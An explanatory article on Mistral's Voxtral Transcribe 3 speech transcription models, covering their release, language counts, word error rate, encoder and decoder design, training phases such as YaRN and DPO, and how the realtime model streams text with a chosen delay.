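# Voxtral Transcribe 3, Mistral's speech transcription model

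## What did Mistral release, and when?

Mistral, an artificial intelligence company in Paris, launched Voxtral Transcribe 3, a family of three speech-to-text models, on 20 October 2026. Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 and Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 transcribe recordings, such as meetings or interviews. Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3 transcribes speech as it happens, for live captions or for a telephone agent that has to answer a caller. Mistral published a long technical account of the models on 1 December 2026.

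The October and December dates are easy to confuse because only the December post has "Voxtral Transcribe 3" in its title. Mistral's October announcement, *Voxtral 3*, uses a broader name that covers the transcription models, a text-to-speech model (Voxtral Mini TTS 3), and a software kit for building voice agents. KIberblick's *Voxtral 3* (2026), a German trade report from the day after the launch, dates it to 20 October, as does Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026), a French review from the week after. TrustList's *Voxtral 3* (2026), a software directory entry, incorrectly gives 22 October.

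Customers got access to the models in October, six weeks before Mistral published its post *Voxtral Transcribe 3* in December. The post explains the design and training and reports tests in more detail. With it, Mistral also published the program it uses to standardize spelling and format before scoring a transcript. The October release was a preview, according to Le Recul, which found all four Voxtral 3 models labeled "Public Preview" in Mistral's documentation. KIberblick warned product teams that names and prices might still change before general availability.

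### What each model is for

Small and Mini both transcribe speech but differ in size. *Voice*, the overview page of Mistral's current audio documentation, recommends Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 for higher-quality transcription of recorded files. Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 is smaller and slightly cheaper, and Mistral uses it in the first example that a new developer runs. Mini can label speakers, timestamp segments of the transcript, and accept a list of unusual words to expect. KIberblick's table of models mentions speaker recognition only beside Small, which could mislead a buyer, because Mistral published nearly equal speaker-labelling scores for both models.

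Small currently only transcribes. Mistral has announced that the model will also translate, summarise and answer questions about a recording, according to KIberblick, but none of these features were available at launch. A customer who wants a summary today has to send the audio to one of Mistral's chat models.

The realtime model makes most sense as part of a voice agent, a program that holds a spoken conversation and acts on it. Le Recul describes how Mistral's kit links three models. Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3 transcribes the caller's speech and detects when the caller has finished. A general language model, Mistral Small 4 in the basic version, determines what to do and operates other software, such as a booking system. The text-to-speech model then speaks the reply. Mistral illustrated this at launch with a staged call in which a woman reads out a reference number, gets it wrong,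 says "sorry" and starts again. The transcription model has to transcribe both sets of digits and the "sorry", and the language model has to determine that the later digits replace the earlier ones.

In its October announcement, Mistral incorrectly listed end-of-turn detection, which is detecting when a speaker has finished so that an agent can answer, as a feature of Voxtral Small Transcribe 3. In its documentation and December post, Mistral lists the feature under the realtime model, which is where a voice agent needs it.

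### Transcription, diarization and tokens

Transcription, or automatic speech recognition (ASR), uses a machine to convert speech into text. It aims to keep the speaker's words in their original language, unlike translation or summary.

Diarization adds speakers to a transcript by working out who said what, and when. The output is usually anonymous labels (speaker 1, speaker 2) with a start and end time for each stretch of talk. Putting real names to the labels is a further step, for which Mistral lets customers supply short reference clips of known voices.

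In batch transcription, which Mistral also calls offline, the model has the whole recording before it produces any text, so it can use later words to identify earlier ones. For example, "bear" and "bare" sound alike, and only the next word distinguishes "bear market" from "bare minimum". A realtime model has to transcribe while the speaker is still talking, with very little of what comes next. Mistral lets customers choose how long the realtime model waits, from 80 milliseconds to 2.4 seconds.

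A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Voxtral models produce a transcript one token at a time. The number of tokens a model can hold at once, called its context, limits the length of what it can process. Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 has a context of 65,536 tokens, and each second of audio takes up the space of 12.5 tokens.

### Word error rate

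The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is word error rate (WER). To compute it, a tester lines the model's transcript up against a correct one and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (S), where the model put a wrong word for a right one; deletions (D), where it left a word out; and insertions (I), where it added a word that nobody spoke. The tester then divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

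WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "please send the signed contract to Marta on Monday morning", and the model produces "please send signed contact to Marta on next Monday morning".

| Correct transcript | Model's transcript | Error |
|---|---|---|
| please send | please send | |
| the | (nothing) | deletion |
| signed | signed | |
| contract | contact | substitution |
| to Marta on | to Marta on | |
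| (nothing) | next | insertion |
| Monday morning | Monday morning | |

The correct transcript has ten words and the model made one mistake of each kind, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. A lower rate is better. If the transcripts can be lined up in more than one way, the tester uses the one with the fewest errors.

The formula gives every word the same weight. In the example, the missing "the" is harmless, "contact" for "contract" could confuse whoever reads the message, and "next" might move the deadline by a week, yet each error adds ten points. The rate can also exceed 100%, because there is no limit on the number of insertions. If a speaker says only "thank you" and the model writes "thank you for watching this video", the four insertions are divided by the two words spoken, which gives a rate of 200%.

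Chinese, Japanese and Thai have no spaces between words, which makes words awkward to count. For those languages, and for Korean, Mistral reports a character error rate (CER), the same calculation with characters in place of words.

Mistral's headline figure for Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 is an average word error rate of about 4%, or one word in 25. At 150 words a minute, that would be about 60 wrong words in ten minutes of speech. However, Mistral measured the rate on people reading single sentences aloud, and conversation is usually harder to transcribe.

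### The earlier generations

Mistral released the first Voxtral models in July 2025. In a weblog note titled *Voxtral*, Simon Willison introduced them as the company's first models to accept audio. They were chat models more than transcription tools. Mistral's technical report, *Voxtral* (2025), describes two models, Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small, that could transcribe and translate speech, answer spoken questions directly, or answer questions about a recording.

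The Transcribe line began as an offshoot of that project. The researchers also trained a version of Mini only on speech paired with its transcript, and named it Voxtral Mini Transcribe. Mistral's documentation page for the model, *Voxtral Mini Transcribe* (2025), dates it to 15 July 2025. Mistral trained the third-generation models with the same pattern of speech followed by transcript. That may be why Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 was released without the question answering and summaries that Voxtral Small had offered 15 months earlier.

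Mistral released Voxtral Transcribe 2 in February 2026, with one model for recordings and another for live speech. Mistral kept that division in Voxtral Transcribe 3 and added a larger model for recordings.

| | Voxtral | Voxtral Transcribe 2 | Voxtral Transcribe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2025 | February 2026 | October 2026 |
| For recordings | Voxtral Small, Voxtral Mini, Voxtral Mini Transcribe | Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | Voxtral Small Transcribe 3, Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 |
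| For live speech | – | Voxtral Realtime | Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3 |
| Parameters | Small 24.3 billion, Mini 4.7 billion | Realtime 4 billion | Mini 4 billion; Small starts from a text model of 119 billion |
| Languages | 9 | 13 | 53 |
| Longest audio | 30 minutes to transcribe, 40 to answer questions about | 3 hours per request | Mini 60 minutes |

People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Mistral's model names are only a rough guide to this size. Mistral published the first Voxtral Mini as a "3B" (3 billion) model, after the text model inside it, but *Voxtral* puts the total at 4.7 billion with the parts that process sound. The Small of 2025 had about 24 billion parameters, while Mistral built Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 on Mistral Small 4, whose full name includes the figure 119B. Mini has stayed near its old size, so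 the gap between Small and Mini is now far wider than the names suggest.

The number of languages the first generation supported is slightly uncertain. Mistral now says it supported nine, but Mistral's *Voxtral Small 1.0 (24B)*, the page that accompanied the downloadable model, named eight: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Hindi, German, Dutch and Italian. For the second generation, Mistral's *Speech Transcription* lists 13 languages, adding Chinese, Arabic, Russian, Japanese and Korean to those eight.

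The figures for audio length look odd because they seem to show a fall from three hours to one. The models' context sizes help explain the limits. The first models had a context of about 32,000 tokens. Forty minutes of audio takes up 30,000 of those, leaving room for a short answer but not a full transcript, which is presumably why Mistral limited transcription to 30 minutes. Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 has twice the context. An hour of audio takes up 45,000 tokens and leaves about 20,000 for the vocabulary list and the transcript.

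Three hours of audio at the same rate would need 135,000 positions, twice the new Mini's limit. The second generation's three-hour limit applied to a single request, and Mistral's service may well have split long files before the model processed them. If so, the two limits measure different things and the models themselves have not regressed. Customers with three-hour recordings should still test one before moving from version 2 to version 3.

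### Fifty languages or fifty-three

Mistral has given two different counts of the languages Voxtral Transcribe 3 supports. In its October announcement, it gave the total as 50, including 24 official languages of the European Union. In December, it gave the total as 53, including 22 official EU languages.

The European Union has exactly 24 official languages, so the October figure implied complete coverage, while the December figure does not. If both counts were right when Mistral published them, the models lost two EU languages and gained five others within six weeks. A miscount in October seems more likely.

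For the launch, Mistral published a chart comparing Small and Mini with five rival models on the 45 languages that all seven support. The listed languages include all the official EU languages except Croatian, Irish and Maltese, 21 in total. If the December count of 22 is correct, Voxtral Transcribe 3 supports one of these three and lacks the other two.

The December figure is the better one to rely on because it is later and Mistral tied it to a test with about three hours of speech in each of the 53 languages. The overview page of the current documentation has no total to check either figure against.

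By the lower count, Voxtral Transcribe 3 covers 22 official EU languages, up from seven in Voxtral Transcribe 2. Many of the other added languages are Asian, including Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi and Telugu. Mistral describes many of the Asian languages as low-resource, meaning developers have relatively little transcribed speech to train a model on.

The realtime model may support fewer than 53 languages. TrustList, a directory, reports that Mistral promises "more than 40 languages" for Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3. This is weak evidence, but a lower number for live speech would not be surprising, so anyone planning live captions in a less common language should check that the realtime model supports it.

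## How does the model turn a recording into text?

Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 and Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 work in the same four steps. Software first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of the strength of each frequency band over time. An audio encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), an adapter shortens the sequence, and a language decoder writes the transcript one token at a time.

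Mistral only outlined this design in December and referred readers to its 2025 technical report, *Voxtral*, for the details. Its detailed published figures therefore describe the older models. Outsiders cannot check whether they also apply to the new ones, because no Voxtral 3 model files were available to download when Bartlett (2026) reported on the launch in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*.

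### From sound to vectors

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, 16,000 per second at the rate Voxtral uses. The 2025 software moves along this list in steps of 160 measurements, or 10 milliseconds, and at each step calculates the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands, so one second of sound becomes 100 columns of 128 numbers. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing, so they are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones. The software stores the logarithm of each strength so that quiet sounds still register beside loud ones.

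Mistral used the audio encoder from Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The encoder first halves the number of columns, to 50 a second, then passes them through a stack of self-attention layers. Each layer updates each column's vector with information from the others, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. The *Voxtral* page in Hugging Face's documentation lists 32 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers.

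This encoder is bidirectional, which means that each vector can draw on later sound as well as earlier sound. If a cough covers the start of a word, the rest of the word can help to identify it. (The realtime model has a causal encoder, which uses only the sound up to the present moment.)

Whisper's encoder takes exactly 30 seconds of audio, which it represents as 1,500 vectors. For longer recordings, Mistral's software computes the spectrogram of the whole recording, cuts it into 30-second chunks, runs the encoder on each chunk separately and joins the results. This saves computation because self-attention compares every vector with every other. An hour of audio makes 120 chunks, each needing 2.25 million comparisons per layer, for a total of 270 million. Processing the hour as one sequence of 180,000 vectors would take 32.4 billion comparisons per layer.

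When a cut between chunks falls in the middle of a word, the encoder processes each half without the other. The decoder can presumably make up for most of the lost context, since it receives the vectors from all the chunks together.

The software pads every recording with silence to the next multiple of 30 seconds, so a 31-second clip goes through the encoder as 60 seconds. When the researchers trained the model without this padding, word error rate barely changed in English but rose by about half a point in French, so they kept the padding.

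### The adapter

The adapter is a small neural network that turns every four consecutive vectors into one. This reduces the rate from 50 vectors a second to 12.5, each covering 80 milliseconds, so half an hour of audio fills 22,500 positions in the decoder's input instead of 90,000.

*Voxtral Realtime* (2026), the technical report on Mistral's previous live model, gives the dimensions of a similar adapter. That adapter joins four vectors of 1,280 numbers end to end and maps the resulting 5,120 numbers to 3,072. The decoder also represents each text token with 3,072 numbers, so it can process audio vectors the same way as text. The 2025 Voxtral Mini's adapter also has 25 million parameters and probably has the same shape.

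The researchers chose 12.5 vectors a second after comparing rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. Transcription accuracy fell only slightly as the rate dropped to 12.5, but at 6.25 the error rate in French rose by more than a percentage point. On a test of spoken questions, the model scored 1.5 points higher at 12.5 than at 50. The researchers guessed that a vector covering 80 milliseconds of audio holds about as much information as a text token, which suits a decoder that first learned from text.

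The table compares the 2025 design with what Mistral has stated about version 3.

| Part | 2025 models | Stated for version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 128 bands, 100 columns a second | – |
| Audio encoder | Whisper large-v3, bidirectional, 640 million parameters | Bidirectional |
| Long recordings | Separate 30-second chunks | – |
| Adapter | Four vectors into one, 12.5 a second | Same type of network, 12.5 a second |
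| Language decoder | Started from Ministral 3B (Mini) or Mistral Small 3.1 (Small) | Started from Ministral 3 3B (Mini) or Mistral Small 4 (Small) |

The blank entries have probably stayed the same, since Mistral describes the new architecture as following the old one. The encoder is the least certain part, because Mistral trained a new one from scratch for Voxtral Realtime and could also have replaced Whisper's encoder in the batch models.

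### The language decoder and its two backbones

The decoder takes in the audio vectors and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually the most probable, adds it to the sequence and runs the decoder again, until the decoder produces a marker for the end. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(transcript | audio) = P(token 1 | audio) × P(token 2 | audio, token 1) × P(token 3 | audio, tokens 1 and 2) × …

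The decoder predicts each token from the earlier tokens as well as the audio, so it can use language patterns where the sound is ambiguous. It has these patterns from the start because Mistral begins with an existing text model, known as the backbone, and trains it further on speech.

Mistral built the 2025 Voxtral Mini on Ministral 3B, a text model from October 2024. In its December post, Mistral also gives "Ministral 3B" as the new Mini's backbone, but links to a later model, Ministral 3 3B. The first 3 in that name is the generation and the second is the size.

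According to the technical report *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral made the later model by shrinking Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. The researchers removed the layers that mattered least, narrowed the rest, and trained the smaller model to match the larger one's predictions. They did this three times, reducing the model to 14 billion parameters, then 8, then 3. The 2025 Voxtral Small also used Mistral Small 3.1 as its text model, so the text model in the new Mini is a smaller descendant of the one in the old Small.

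The model lost some knowledge when it was shrunk. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the 3B model answered 59.2% of questions correctly, compared with 79.3% for Mistral Small 3.1. This loss may matter for transcribing names, since Mistral found that larger backbones help with them.

Mistral's *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512*, the download page for the backbone, lists 3.4 billion parameters for language and 0.4 billion for processing images. Adding the 2025 encoder and adapter to the language part gives about 4.1 billion, close to the 4 billion that Mistral stated for Mini at launch, so Mistral probably dropped the image part, which a transcription model does not need. We can't tell from this total which encoder Mini has, because Voxtral Realtime has a larger encoder and 4.4 billion parameters in total, which Mistral also rounded to 4 billion.

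Small's backbone, Mistral Small 4, is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its parameters are in 128 parallel sub-networks called "experts", and the model uses only four of them for each token. *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (Mistral, 2026) gives a total of 119 billion parameters, with 6 billion active for each token, or 8 billion including the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, software for running language models, gives 6.5 billion active parameters and mentions one more expert that the model uses for every token.

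The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number active determines how much computation each token takes. If Mistral kept all the experts, Small's decoder needs about 35 times as much memory as Mini's but only about twice the computation per token. The 2025 Voxtral Small used all 22.9 billion of its decoder's parameters for every token. The new Small has about five times as many parameters but uses only about a third of the computation per token.

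### What goes into the decoder

The decoder receives everything as one sequence, which includes some special tokens. These are markers with a fixed meaning that do not occur in ordinary text. Mistral published the full order:

| Part of the sequence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Start marker | Mistral's software |
| Audio vectors, 12.5 for each second | Encoder and adapter |
| Context-bias marker, then names, terms or background text (optional) | The customer |
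| Repeat marker, which calls for a transcript | Mistral's software |
| Marker asking for the language to be identified (optional) | The settings of the request |
| Timestamp marker and speaker marker (optional) | The settings of the request |
| Language code | The customer, or the decoder |
| Transcript | The decoder |
| End marker | The decoder |

The decoder works from left to right, so each token can depend only on what comes before it. Putting the audio and the customer's terms before the transcript lets every word of the transcript depend on all of them.

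Suppose a customer uploads 30 seconds of a French sales call, asks for speaker labels, supplies the product name "Voxtral" and does not specify the language. The sequence begins with the start marker, 375 audio vectors, the product name preceded by its marker, the repeat marker, and the three markers for language, timestamps and speakers. The decoder then produces the code for French, followed by the words, with a speaker number and start and end times for each stretch of talk, and finally the end marker.

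If the customer had specified French, the software would have inserted the code itself. Mistral calls this language forcing. It prevents a mistake in the code, which all the words that follow depend on.

The markers for context bias, language, timestamps and speakers switch the model between modes. Mistral "masks" them in training and "prefills" them in use. Masking most likely means that the training program leaves these tokens out when it scores the model's predictions. In that case, the quantity it tries to minimise, the loss, is

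loss = − Σ mₜ log P(tokenₜ | everything before it)

where mₜ is 0 for a masked token and 1 for a token that the model has to learn to produce.

Training masks the markers, meaning it does not score the model on predicting them, because a recording contains no information about whether the customer wants speaker labels. If training scored the model on the speaker marker, the model could only learn how often the marker appears in the training data, and it might then add labels that nobody had requested. With masking, the model learns only what to write when the marker is present or absent. The software inserts the chosen markers before the decoder produces anything, a step called prefilling, so the customer decides which ones to use.

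Mistral does not mask the language code, presumably because the decoder has to produce it when the customer has not supplied one.

### Pre-training and the repetition pattern

Mistral trained version 3 in four phases: pre-training, context extension, a learning-rate cooldown and preference optimization. Pre-training was the longest phase and covered a wide variety of audio. Mistral has not published the number of hours.

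All of it followed what Mistral calls the repetition pattern, in which each piece of audio is followed by its own transcript. *Voxtral* also describes a continuation pattern, in which each piece of audio is followed by the transcript of the next piece. Suppose a speaker says "The train was late" and then "so we took a taxi". Given the audio of "The train was late", the model has to produce those same words under repetition, but "so we took a taxi" under continuation. Continuation therefore requires the model to work out what the speaker meant and what might plausibly come next.

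The researchers tested each pattern's contribution by varying the mix in training. A model trained only on repetition transcribed well but scored almost zero on spoken questions. A model trained only on continuation answered questions well but transcribed with a word error rate of nearly 60%. An even mix did about as well on each task as the model that specialised in it, and Mistral used that mix for the 2025 chat models. Mistral introduced the repeat marker then to signal which kind of text the decoder should produce.

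An even mix has little downside, but Mistral may have used repetition alone for version 3 because any gain in accuracy helps a product sold for transcription. In 2025 results on FLEURS, a test of read sentences, Voxtral Mini Transcribe, the repetition-only version of Voxtral Mini, had an average error rate of 5.5%, against 7.1% for Voxtral Mini. It made fewer errors in eight of nine languages, with Hindi the exception. Arabic accounts for most of the difference in the averages (14.6% against 25.4%). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the patterns, because Voxtral Mini had also gone through further training as a chat model.

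Version 3 had no continuation training, so Mistral will probably have to train the model on other kinds of data before it can add the question answering it has announced for Small. The 2025 test model, trained only on repetition, was almost unable to answer questions.

In 2025, when a training recording had no transcript, the researchers used another speech recognition model to write one. This makes far more audio usable, but the new model can learn that model's mistakes. If Mistral did the same for version 3, the later training phases could correct some of those mistakes.

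### Doubling the context

In the second phase, Mistral doubled the model's context. Mini ended up with 65,536 positions, so it must have started with 32,768, the same as the 2025 models.

That would have been too few for an hour of audio, which takes up 60 × 60 × 12.5 = 45,000 positions before the model outputs any text.

| Recording | Audio vectors | Left for text in 32,768 | Left for text in 65,536 |
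|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22,500 | 10,268 | 43,036 |
| 40 minutes | 30,000 | 2,768 | 35,536 |
| 60 minutes | 45,000 | does not fit | 20,536 |
| 80 minutes | 60,000 | does not fit | 5,536 |

Mistral has not published a calculation behind its limits of 30 minutes in 2025 and 60 minutes now, but a rough one gives similar results. Each minute of audio uses 750 positions. If people speak 150 words a minute and each word takes k tokens to write, the transcript uses another 150k, and the longest recording that fits is

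minutes = context / (750 + 150k)

| Tokens per word (k) | Context of 32,768 | Context of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 35 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 2 | 31 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 3 | 27 minutes | 55 minutes |

English usually needs between one and two tokens a word, so 30 and 60 minutes are sensible limits with a little room to spare. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, often needs more for languages that are rare in its training data. At three tokens a word, an hour of steady talk would not fit. Speaker labels, timestamps and a long list of terms also take up space. Anyone transcribing hour-long recordings in languages such as Malayalam or Telugu should check that the transcript isn't cut off at the end.

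Language models tend to fail at positions beyond those used in training, so Mistral used a method called YaRN to let the model handle longer input. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) designed YaRN for models that track word order with rotary position embeddings, as Ministral 3 does.

A rotary embedding works like a set of clock hands. The model splits a vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a hand, and turns the hand by an angle proportional to the vector's position in the sequence. Hand d turns by

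θ_d = 10,000^(−2d/D)

radians per position, where D is the length of the vector. The fastest hand goes round in about six positions and the slowest takes tens of thousands. When the model compares two vectors, the difference between their angles shows how far apart they are.

In a sequence longer than any in training, the slow hands reach angles that the model has never encountered. An earlier fix was to slow down every hand by the same factor s, the new context length divided by the old. That keeps the angles in the familiar range, but it also slows the fast hands, which the model needs to tell neighbouring positions apart. YaRN treats the hands differently according to how many positions each takes for a full turn:

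- Hands that complete many turns within the old context keep their speed.
- Hands that do not complete even one turn slow down by the full factor s.
- Hands in between slow down by an intermediate amount.

For Llama models, Peng and colleagues recommend thresholds of 32 turns and one turn. Mistral has not published its own settings, but with these values and a context of 32,768 positions, hands that complete a turn in under 1,024 positions, or about 82 seconds of audio, would keep their speed. The model would therefore represent order within a sentence as before. Only hands that take longer than 32,768 positions, or almost 44 minutes, would slow to half speed.

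YaRN also multiplies by 1/t the scores that determine each vector's weight, where √(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1. For a doubling, this raises the scores by about 14%, which concentrates the weight on fewer positions. Some further training then adapts the model to the new angles. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2's context 16-fold with only 400 training steps, so Mistral's doubling probably took little training.

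Mistral has not explained why it needed YaRN here, and the reason isn't obvious. Both backbones could already handle about 256,000 tokens of text, and Mistral had used YaRN to extend Ministral 3's context from 16,384 to 262,144 tokens. A context that size would hold almost six hours of audio. Perhaps the model's ability to handle long contexts weakened while it trained on short speech clips, or Mistral went back to a shorter context to save computation.

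### Cooldown and preference optimization

Training makes many small corrections to the model's parameters, and the learning rate sets the size of each one. Large corrections make quick progress at first but later overshoot. In the third phase, Mistral lowered the rate for a short period and used only high-quality examples, so that the parameters could settle. It has not said what counts as high quality. Carefully checked human transcripts would be an obvious choice, especially if machine-written ones were common in pre-training.

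The fourth phase was offline direct preference optimization (DPO). In the earlier phases, the model learned by predicting the next token of a correct transcript. In DPO, it learned from pairs of outputs for the same input, one better than the other.

The method comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The standard approach at the time was to train a second model to give each output a score, or reward, and then to train the language model by trial and error to earn high rewards without drifting too far from where it began. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the second model is unnecessary. If π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before the phase, the ratio of their probabilities can stand in for the reward:

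reward(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the input, y is an output, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. (The full expression has another term that depends only on x, which cancels when two outputs for the same input are compared.) With y_w for the better output and y_l for the worse, the loss for one pair is

loss = − log σ( reward(x, y_w) − reward(x, y_l) )

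where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a speaker says "thank you, goodbye". The better output matches those words, and the worse one is "thank you thank you thank you". At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both rewards are zero and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better output and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. Each step raises one probability and lowers the other, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence.

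Mistral says this phase fixes "targeted issues exhibited by the model" but doesn't name them. One is probably endless repetition, a known fault of Mistral's text models. *Ministral 3* describes using preference optimization against it, with any output stuck in a loop automatically counted as the worse of its pair. The method would also suit skipped passages and words invented during silence. Next-token training is poor at removing such faults because the text so far is always correct in the training examples, so the model gets no practice continuing after its own mistakes.

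"Offline" means the pairs are collected before the phase begins. In the online variant, the model keeps producing new outputs to compare as it trains. Mistral preferred the online variant for Ministral 3 and found it improved the 2025 chat models' answers more than the offline version did. But the online variant raised Voxtral Small's word error rate on short English recordings from 6.31% to 6.50%, while the offline version left it almost unchanged at 6.32%. That may be why Mistral chose offline DPO for a model that only transcribes. Mistral has not published version 3's error rates from before and after the phase, so we can't tell how much it helped.

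## How does the realtime model write while someone is still speaking?

Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3 writes each word a fixed time after the speaker finishes it, and customers choose the delay. A longer delay gives the model more of the speech that follows each word, so it makes fewer errors, but captions and voice agents' replies come later.

*Voxtral Realtime*, Mistral's February 2026 technical report on its previous live model, describes the method. Version 3 keeps the main parts, but the report's dimensions, training details and error rates are for the earlier model.

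### Why the batch encoder cannot stream

The bidirectional encoder in the batch models relies on later sound, which does not exist yet in live speech. Each new moment of audio would change the vectors the encoder had already computed. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026), which adapts Whisper for live use, notes that the original Whisper also has to encode its whole 30-second window before it writes anything.

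A common workaround is to run a batch model on short chunks of audio as they arrive. But the model learned to transcribe with later audio available, and now has to transcribe without it. According to *Voxtral Realtime*, this mismatch gets worse as the delay gets shorter. Rerunning Whisper's encoder is also wasteful, because each run takes the full 2.25 million comparisons per layer, no matter how little of the audio is new.

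A causal encoder never changes a vector after computing it, so the software can store intermediate results and process only the new audio. Mistral's encoder has 970 million parameters, about 50% more than Whisper's. Each layer uses at most the last 750 vectors, or 15 seconds of audio, so the four vectors the encoder adds every 80 milliseconds require at most 3,000 comparisons per layer.

The causal encoder can't use later audio to improve its vectors for an earlier moment, such as when a cough hides the start of a word. The decoder can make up for some of this because it writes after a delay. When the delay is 480 milliseconds, it receives six more audio vectors after the end of a word before it starts to write that word.

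The decoder's view of the past is also limited, to 8,192 positions, or almost 11 minutes. These two limits stop memory use from growing, so a stream can run for as long as someone keeps speaking. Unlike the batch Mini, though, the realtime model can't look back directly at a name from the start of an hour-long meeting.

Version 3 also has a causal encoder. The one apparent change is grouped-query attention, which Mistral now lists among the encoder's features. The February model used it only in the decoder. With this technique, several parts of an attention layer share the same stored data, which reduces the memory each live stream needs and should let one server handle more calls.

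### Audio and text on the same clock

The realtime model uses delayed streams modeling, a method that Zeghidour and colleagues published in 2025. The method places audio and text side by side on one timeline, divided into 80-millisecond frames, and shifts the text later by a fixed number of frames. Mistral adopted it because a live model can't take in all of the audio before writing any text, as the batch models do.

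In each frame, the decoder takes in one vector and produces one token. The input is the sum of the audio vector for that frame and the vector for the token it produced in the frame before:

input(t) = audio(t) + text(t − 1)

The transcript adds no positions because the text shares them with the audio. An hour of speech fills 45,000 positions, including the transcript. vLLM's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602*, a guide to running the February model, gives the same figure.

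Speech has fewer text tokens than audio frames, so the decoder needs something to output when there is no text to write. Mistral added two tokens to the decoder's vocabulary for this: a padding token, which fills those frames, and a word marker, which signals that text is about to start. *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (2026) points out that the decoder scores every token in its vocabulary in every frame, even when it only outputs padding. This extra computation may be one reason why Mistral charges more for live transcription than for recordings.

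For training, Mistral needs recordings with a timestamp for each word. *Look Less, Hear Better* (2026), which reproduces the method, gives a formula for the frame in which each word starts to appear:

t = ⌈e / Δ⌉ + τ

Here e is when the word ends, Δ is the length of a frame (80 milliseconds), τ is the delay in frames, and the brackets mean rounding up. In Mistral's version, the word marker goes in frame t and the text follows it.

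Suppose a caller says "This is a referral", and the four words end at 230, 410, 470 and 1,100 milliseconds. A delay of 480 milliseconds is six frames. "This" ends during frame 3, so its marker goes in frame 9. Both "is" and "a" end during frame 6, so they share a marker in frame 12. "Referral" ends during frame 14, which puts its marker in frame 20. If the tokenizer splits "referral" into "refer" and "ral", the model's output looks like this:

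| Frame | Frame ends at | What the caller is saying | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 640 ms | "This is a ref-" | padding |
| 9 | 720 ms | "referral" | word marker |
| 10 | 800 ms | "referral" | This |
| 11 | 880 ms | "referral" | padding |
| 12 | 960 ms | "referral" | word marker |
| 13 | 1,040 ms | "referral" | is |
| 14 | 1,120 ms | end of "referral" | a |
| 15–19 | 1,520 ms | (silence) | padding |
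| 20 | 1,600 ms | (silence) | word marker |
| 21 | 1,680 ms | (silence) | refer |
| 22 | 1,760 ms | (silence) | ral |

"This" appears when the caller is halfway through "referral". The last piece of "referral" appears 660 milliseconds after the caller finishes the word: 480 for the delay, 20 for rounding up to a whole frame, and 160 for the two text tokens that follow the marker. Computation and the network add more time. The wait for a complete word is therefore always somewhat longer than the delay setting.

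One token per frame also limits the model to 12.5 tokens a second. At 150 words a minute, with 1.3 tokens and one marker per word, English needs about six tokens a second. A language that takes three tokens per word would need ten, so the text could fall behind a fast speaker. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* describes the same constraint in a different model, where one token per 200 milliseconds would be too few for fast speech.

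Sharing a marker between words leaves the model slightly less to write, and Mistral also chose it because it improved training. The researchers trained one model with a marker before every word and another with shared markers, then tested both on three languages. The model with shared markers learned much faster and made fewer errors. The text backbone had learned from ordinary writing, in which one word directly follows another, and a marker between every pair of words breaks up those sequences.

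### Telling the model which delay to use

Mistral wanted one model that could work at any delay, so it trained the model with delays picked at random from 30 values between 80 and 2,400 milliseconds. For the same audio, the correct frame for the marker before "This" is therefore frame 4 at the shortest delay and frame 33 at the longest. The model must receive the delay as an input to learn where to place the word.

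Mistral supplies the delay through a step called RMS normalization. The decoder has 26 layers, each with two parts: an attention part, which gathers information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Before each part, the layer divides the vector by the root mean square of its numbers, which keeps vectors at a steady size as they pass through the model. Mistral's adaptive version, Ada RMS-Norm, adds a factor that depends on the delay:

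h = x + Attention( RMSNorm(x) )

y = h + FeedForward( RMSNorm(h) ⊙ (1 + g(τ)) )

The vector x enters the layer and y leaves it, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. A small network uses the delay to calculate g(τ), a list of 3,072 adjustments. An adjustment of 0.2 makes the matching number in the vector grow by 20%, and an adjustment of zero leaves it unchanged. Changing the delay therefore strengthens some of the signals that reach the feed-forward network and weakens others, and training determines which. This adds only about 5 million parameters to a model of 4.4 billion.

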